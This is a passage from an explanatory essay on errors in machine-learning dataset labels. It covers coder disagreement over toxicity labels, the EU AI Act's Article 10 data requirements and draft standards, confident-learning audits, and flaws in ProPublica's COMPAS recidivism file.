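Even when a dataset preserves coders' disagreements, a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. If a developer predicts the distribution of labels and then removes whatever more than half of coders would call toxic, the majority still decides. A lower threshold gives minorities more influence. In the earlier example, removing anything that at least 15% of coders find harmful would protect the group that made up a fifth of the pool.

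A low threshold also gives more influence to mistakes. According to research that Xu and Jurgens cite, coders contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In Jigsaw's data, the average chance of a mistake was about 12%. If that rate applied to every comment, an average of 12% of coders would flag a comment that nobody really found toxic, and about 27% would flag one that a fifth really found toxic.

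With 100 coders, the harmless comment would get about 12 flags and the other about 27, so a developer could usually tell the two apart. With five coders, the harmless comment would get at least one flag 47% of the time and the other 80% of the time, so a single flag would not reliably distinguish them. When the panel is small, even a developer who wants to protect minorities has reason to be cautious about treating every dissenting label as a minority view.

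Collecting 100 labels for every item would be too expensive for most datasets, but a team can do it for a sample. Gordon and colleagues suggest about 1,000 examples, too few to train a good classifier, are enough to estimate how much disagreement a classifier would face. The team could also ask some coders to label the same items again to separate slips from stable opinions. It could then decide whether to rewrite the instructions, recruit more people from a particular group or send disputed comments to human moderators.

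## What it means to call a dataset free of errors

However developers settle disputes among coders, European law may soon require them to keep the resulting labels as free of errors as possible. Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act covers the data that companies use to train and test high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, and complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". *Recital 67*, a passage in the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that this includes the labels, but neither text defines an error.

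### How the wording changed

The 2021 proposal for the Act required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", whether or not that was possible. In the 2022 workshop paper *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, Liza argued that nobody could show they had complied. No theory establishes how much data a neural network needs, so a company cannot prove that its data are complete. When a model learns from unlabelled text or images, it is also unclear what would count as an error. Liza feared that a company could declare its data sufficient and nobody would have a principled way to disagree.

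The final wording of Article 10 no longer requires perfection, but it leaves "error" undefined. Having labels does not settle what counts as an error, because a label can be a correct record of one thing and an incorrect record of another. The Commission's own non-binding summary of the article omits the qualification and describes the required datasets as "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

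### Which crime-related systems the rule covers

Article 10 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's pages *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes* give examples.

| System | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Reoffending score for use by police on detained suspects, or by probation officers, prisons or criminal courts | High-risk |
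| Prediction that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Monitoring of online posts to flag users as possible extremists | High-risk |
| Software that suggests to a judge how the law applies to the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Forecast of where and when crimes will happen, without identifying anyone | Not high-risk |

AI software that did the same job as COMPAS in a European court would therefore have to meet Article 10, but maps like PredPol's would not. This gap is odd because Article 10 requires developers to look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That describes a feedback loop, and most research on such loops concerns place-based systems. Annex III also does not mention toxicity classifiers that only sort comments for moderators.

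The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It is narrow, because *Article 5* exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to" a crime. The Commission counts detention on suspicion of an offence as such a fact. The only thing anyone can verify about an arrest is that the police made it, yet an arrest can help move a tool from the banned list to the high-risk list.

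The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use an existing tool for more than three years from now before its data had to meet the standard.

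A new Article 4a in the same amendment restates when developers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Without data on ethnic origin, a developer could not tell whether the labels were wrong more often for one ethnic group than for another.

### What the draft standards say about labels

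European standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. The draft on datasets, prEN 18284, will define ways to measure "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. Davenport (2025), who leads the working group responsible for the draft, outlined it as it stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The outline has separate sections for raw data and for annotations (the labels people add), each with a part on removing bias. The companion draft on bias, prEN 18283, makes the same division. This is a sensible start, because a company can label a comment wrongly even if it stored the text accurately.

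How to measure the bias is less settled, and Davenport asks for help with this in his slides. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so it may also cover other kinds. But a company's own specification is a poor test of label bias, because a model specified to "predict rearrest" can meet that specification while reproducing unequal policing.

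*Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, described both documents as still being drafted. The July 2026 amendment cites the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

### Four ways a label can be wrong

"Error" can refer to at least four problems, and they differ in whether a correct value exists and where someone would look for it.

| Problem | Correct value | How to check | Can cleaning remove it? |
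|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in recording | What the original document says, or what the coder meant | Compare a sample with the originals, or ask the coder again | Mostly |
| Departure from the guidelines | The label that the written rule gives | Have trained reviewers apply the rule to a sample | Yes, where the rule is clear |
| Proxy that misses its construct | The true outcome, Y* | Find an independent measure of the outcome | No |
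| Construct on which people disagree | None, until someone chooses a definition or a group of judges | Measure how opinion divides | No |

Slips are the easiest errors to deal with because someone can go back to the source. For example, a clerk may type the wrong date of birth, or a coder may click "toxic" when they mean "harmless".

A label can also be copied accurately from its source and still break the dataset's own rules. If the rule is to count arrests for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, an arrest in the twenty-fifth month should not count, even if the clerk copied it correctly. Some coders in the DICES data appear to have made this kind of mistake when they judged a user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. The guidelines did not cover other cases, such as whether a chatbot may change the subject, and those cases have no correct label until someone adds a rule.

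When a proxy does not accurately measure its construct, the correct value exists but is not in the dataset. In the health-care study, for example, even perfectly accurate cost records would not have measured how ill patients were. Fixing the problem requires a different label or a correction that uses evidence from outside the dataset.

If people disagree about what a label is meant to measure, even perfect observation can't settle which labels are correct. A complete record of everyone's conduct would answer nearly every question about who reoffended, but not whether a joke was toxic. A dataset's maker can "clean" toxicity labels by deleting disputed comments or dropping coders who often dissent, but people outside the dataset will disagree as much as before.

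### An arrest and a comment

Suppose police arrest a man for assault fourteen months after a court assessed his risk, and a clerk copies the name, date and charge correctly. The arrest falls within the two-year rule, so the label accurately records that he was arrested, but it may be wrong about whether he offended, because he may be innocent. If a neighbour committed the same offence without being caught, the neighbour's label would wrongly indicate no offence, even though the clerk had made no mistake.

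Whether a dataset is free of errors depends on what its labels are supposed to record. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 people in each group reoffend, and police arrest 20 of them in group A and 14 in group B. All 200 labels are correct as records of arrest, so an auditor who compared them with the police files would report an error rate of zero. If the labels are meant to record reoffending, 20 are wrong in group A and 26 in group B.

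Suppose five coders all label a comment "harmless". If each had a 12% chance of clicking the wrong button, all five would do so about once in 40,000 times, so slips are a very unlikely explanation. But all five could misread the comment, as both students misread the hand gestures in the Chicago tweets, or guess wrongly about whether it will drive people away.

A unanimous label also does not show that a comment is uncontroversial. In the earlier example, where only a fifth of the available coders would recognise the comment as an insult, five coders chosen at random would all call it harmless 33% of the time.

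### What a label audit can find

Checking every label in a large dataset by hand is too expensive, so researchers often use a model to pick out suspicious ones. Northcutt and colleagues did this with a method called confident learning in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

The method begins by splitting the data into parts. A model trained on all the other parts predicts the labels in the one left out, and this is repeated until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. Each label then gets a threshold, which is the average probability the model assigns to that label among the items that carry it. An item labelled i is suspect if, for some other label j,

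P(j | item) ≥ average P(j) among items labelled j.

For example, suppose the model gives comments labelled "toxic" an average 70% chance of being toxic. A comment labelled "harmless" that gets an 85% chance is suspect, and a person should read it again.

Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to ten popular test sets and had people check the labels it flagged. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The figure is a minimum because the method can miss wrong labels. Removing or correcting the errors did not change how models ranked on these benchmarks, but they warn that such errors could mislead developers about which model would work best in practice.

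Many of those test sets consist of pictures, for which there is usually a clear answer that most labels get right. Confident learning depends on this because it finds labels that disagree with the pattern in the rest of the data. It cannot find a mistake that is repeated consistently throughout the data.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 harmless tweets with similar African American English wording, and coders labelled 90 of them offensive. A model trained on these labels will give such tweets about a 90% chance of being offensive. If the threshold is 80%, the method will flag the ten correct labels and miss the 90 wrong ones. Human review may not help, because if each reviewer has a 90% chance of calling such a tweet offensive, a majority of three will do so 97% of the time. The review would then "correct" nearly all of the ten, making the dataset more consistent but less accurate. The theory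 behind the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, and bias against a dialect violates that assumption.

Arrest data are also hard to audit because a surprising outcome can be correct. In the New York study of COMPAS, 9.1% of people with the lowest score had a new arrest. An audit that used the arrest rate for each score as its prediction would flag all of these arrests, even though they happened, because people with the lowest score were the least likely to be arrested. It would mostly miss people who reoffended without being caught, because their label, "no new arrest", is common among people like them.

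### Faults in ProPublica's COMPAS file

ProPublica's published data on Broward County contain ordinary mistakes, such as cases its reporters matched to the wrong person's criminal records. More careful matching would remove most of these mistakes.

The larger error, described earlier, was that ProPublica kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had already been rearrested. Barenstein found it by plotting defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment, which showed that the most recently assessed defendants in the file were all recidivists. The corrected rearrest rate of 36.2% implies that about 1,000 of the 7,214 people in the file should not have been there.

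Each of those 1,000 records could be accurate, because the mistake was in the set as a whole and could be found only by examining the records together. An auditor could compare every record with court papers and find nothing wrong. Confident learning would also miss the mistake, because it examines labels one at a time.

How much the error matters depends on which statistic is calculated from the data. The extra recidivists barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but they inflated the share of high scorers with a new arrest, the figure Northpointe relied on in its defence.

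A small number of wrong labels can change a fairness result. An error rate of 3.3%, the average that Northcutt and colleagues found, would mean 81 wrong labels among the 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's analysis. In the sensitivity analysis by Fogliato and colleagues, 20 undetected reoffenders were enough to overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated, provided all of them had a score of 8. Readers can therefore learn little about a fairness result from an overall error rate unless the auditor also reports which records are wrong.

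Computer scientists have since used the file as a benchmark for comparing fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that pretrial risk assessment datasets are poorly suited to this use. The data contain measurement errors and biases, and the benchmark leaves out the decisions of judges and other officials, through which a score affects defendants. A method that equalises error rates in the file may therefore not equalise them in court. Correcting Barenstein's 1,000 records would not answer this objection, which is about how researchers use the file.

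### What a dataset's maker can claim

Few makers of large datasets could truthfully call them free of errors, but many could say how many labels they checked, what they checked them against, and how many were wrong. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found 15 wrong matches, which suggests that roughly 2% to 6% of its cases had the wrong criminal records. Even if a random sample of 400 labels contained no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 54 wrong labels in a file of 7,214 people. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb, which is to divide three by the sample size.

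A claim that a dataset is free of errors covers slips and perhaps departures from the guidelines. For the other problems, a maker has to explain what the labels are and where they come from. Article 10(2) lists matters that a developer's data practices must address, and the table shows how five of them apply to the two main kinds of data.

| Matter in Article 10(2) | Rearrest data | Toxicity labels |
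|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Which police and court records, and why officials collected them | Which website, and whether a keyword search picked the comments |
| Labelling and aggregation | Which arrests count, and over what period | Instructions, number of coders for each comment, and voting rule |
| What the data are supposed to measure | Arrest, or offending with arrest as a proxy | Coders' own reactions, a written rule, or the effect on readers |
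| Possible biases | Differences in arrest rates by offence, place and group | Who the coders were, and how they label different dialects |
| Gaps | People in jail, and crimes nobody reported | Groups with few or no coders |

Computer scientists had proposed similar documentation before the Act. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues listed questions for makers to answer when they release data, including whether the dataset contains any errors or sources of noise. But more than half of the hate-speech datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed gave no information about who the coders were, so a developer who bought one of these could not complete the right-hand column.

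A company might reply that the law requires only the best possible effort, judged by the system's purpose, and not the impossible things critics have read into it. This answers Liza's worry about perfection well, and it makes sense for slips, where more effort means fewer mistakes. A company that had checked a random sample and fixed the errors it found would have a reasonable case that it had complied.

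The reference to purpose is harder on the company, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose to include what its provider says in instructions and advertising. If the company advertises that its system predicts reoffending, arrest labels have a known fault that cleaning can't remove. The company could claim only to predict rearrest, and its labels would then be nearly free of errors. But a judge deciding whether to detain someone wants to know about the crimes that person might commit, and would have to be told that the score doesn't measure them.

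Nobody can record undetected crime, but it is unclear whether that excuses the gap between arrests and offending under the words "the best extent possible". Even if it does, the company must state what its data are supposed to measure, examine them for bias and take appropriate measures against any it finds. For drug arrests, that could mean using a narrower label or leaving out an input that mostly reflects where the police patrol.

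When people disagree about the construct being labelled, more effort can't make the labels more correct, because no correct value exists. The maker of a toxicity dataset can still describe its labels accurately, as the judgements of certain people given certain instructions, combined by a certain rule. Publishing each coder's label, with names removed, would let later users combine the labels by a different rule.
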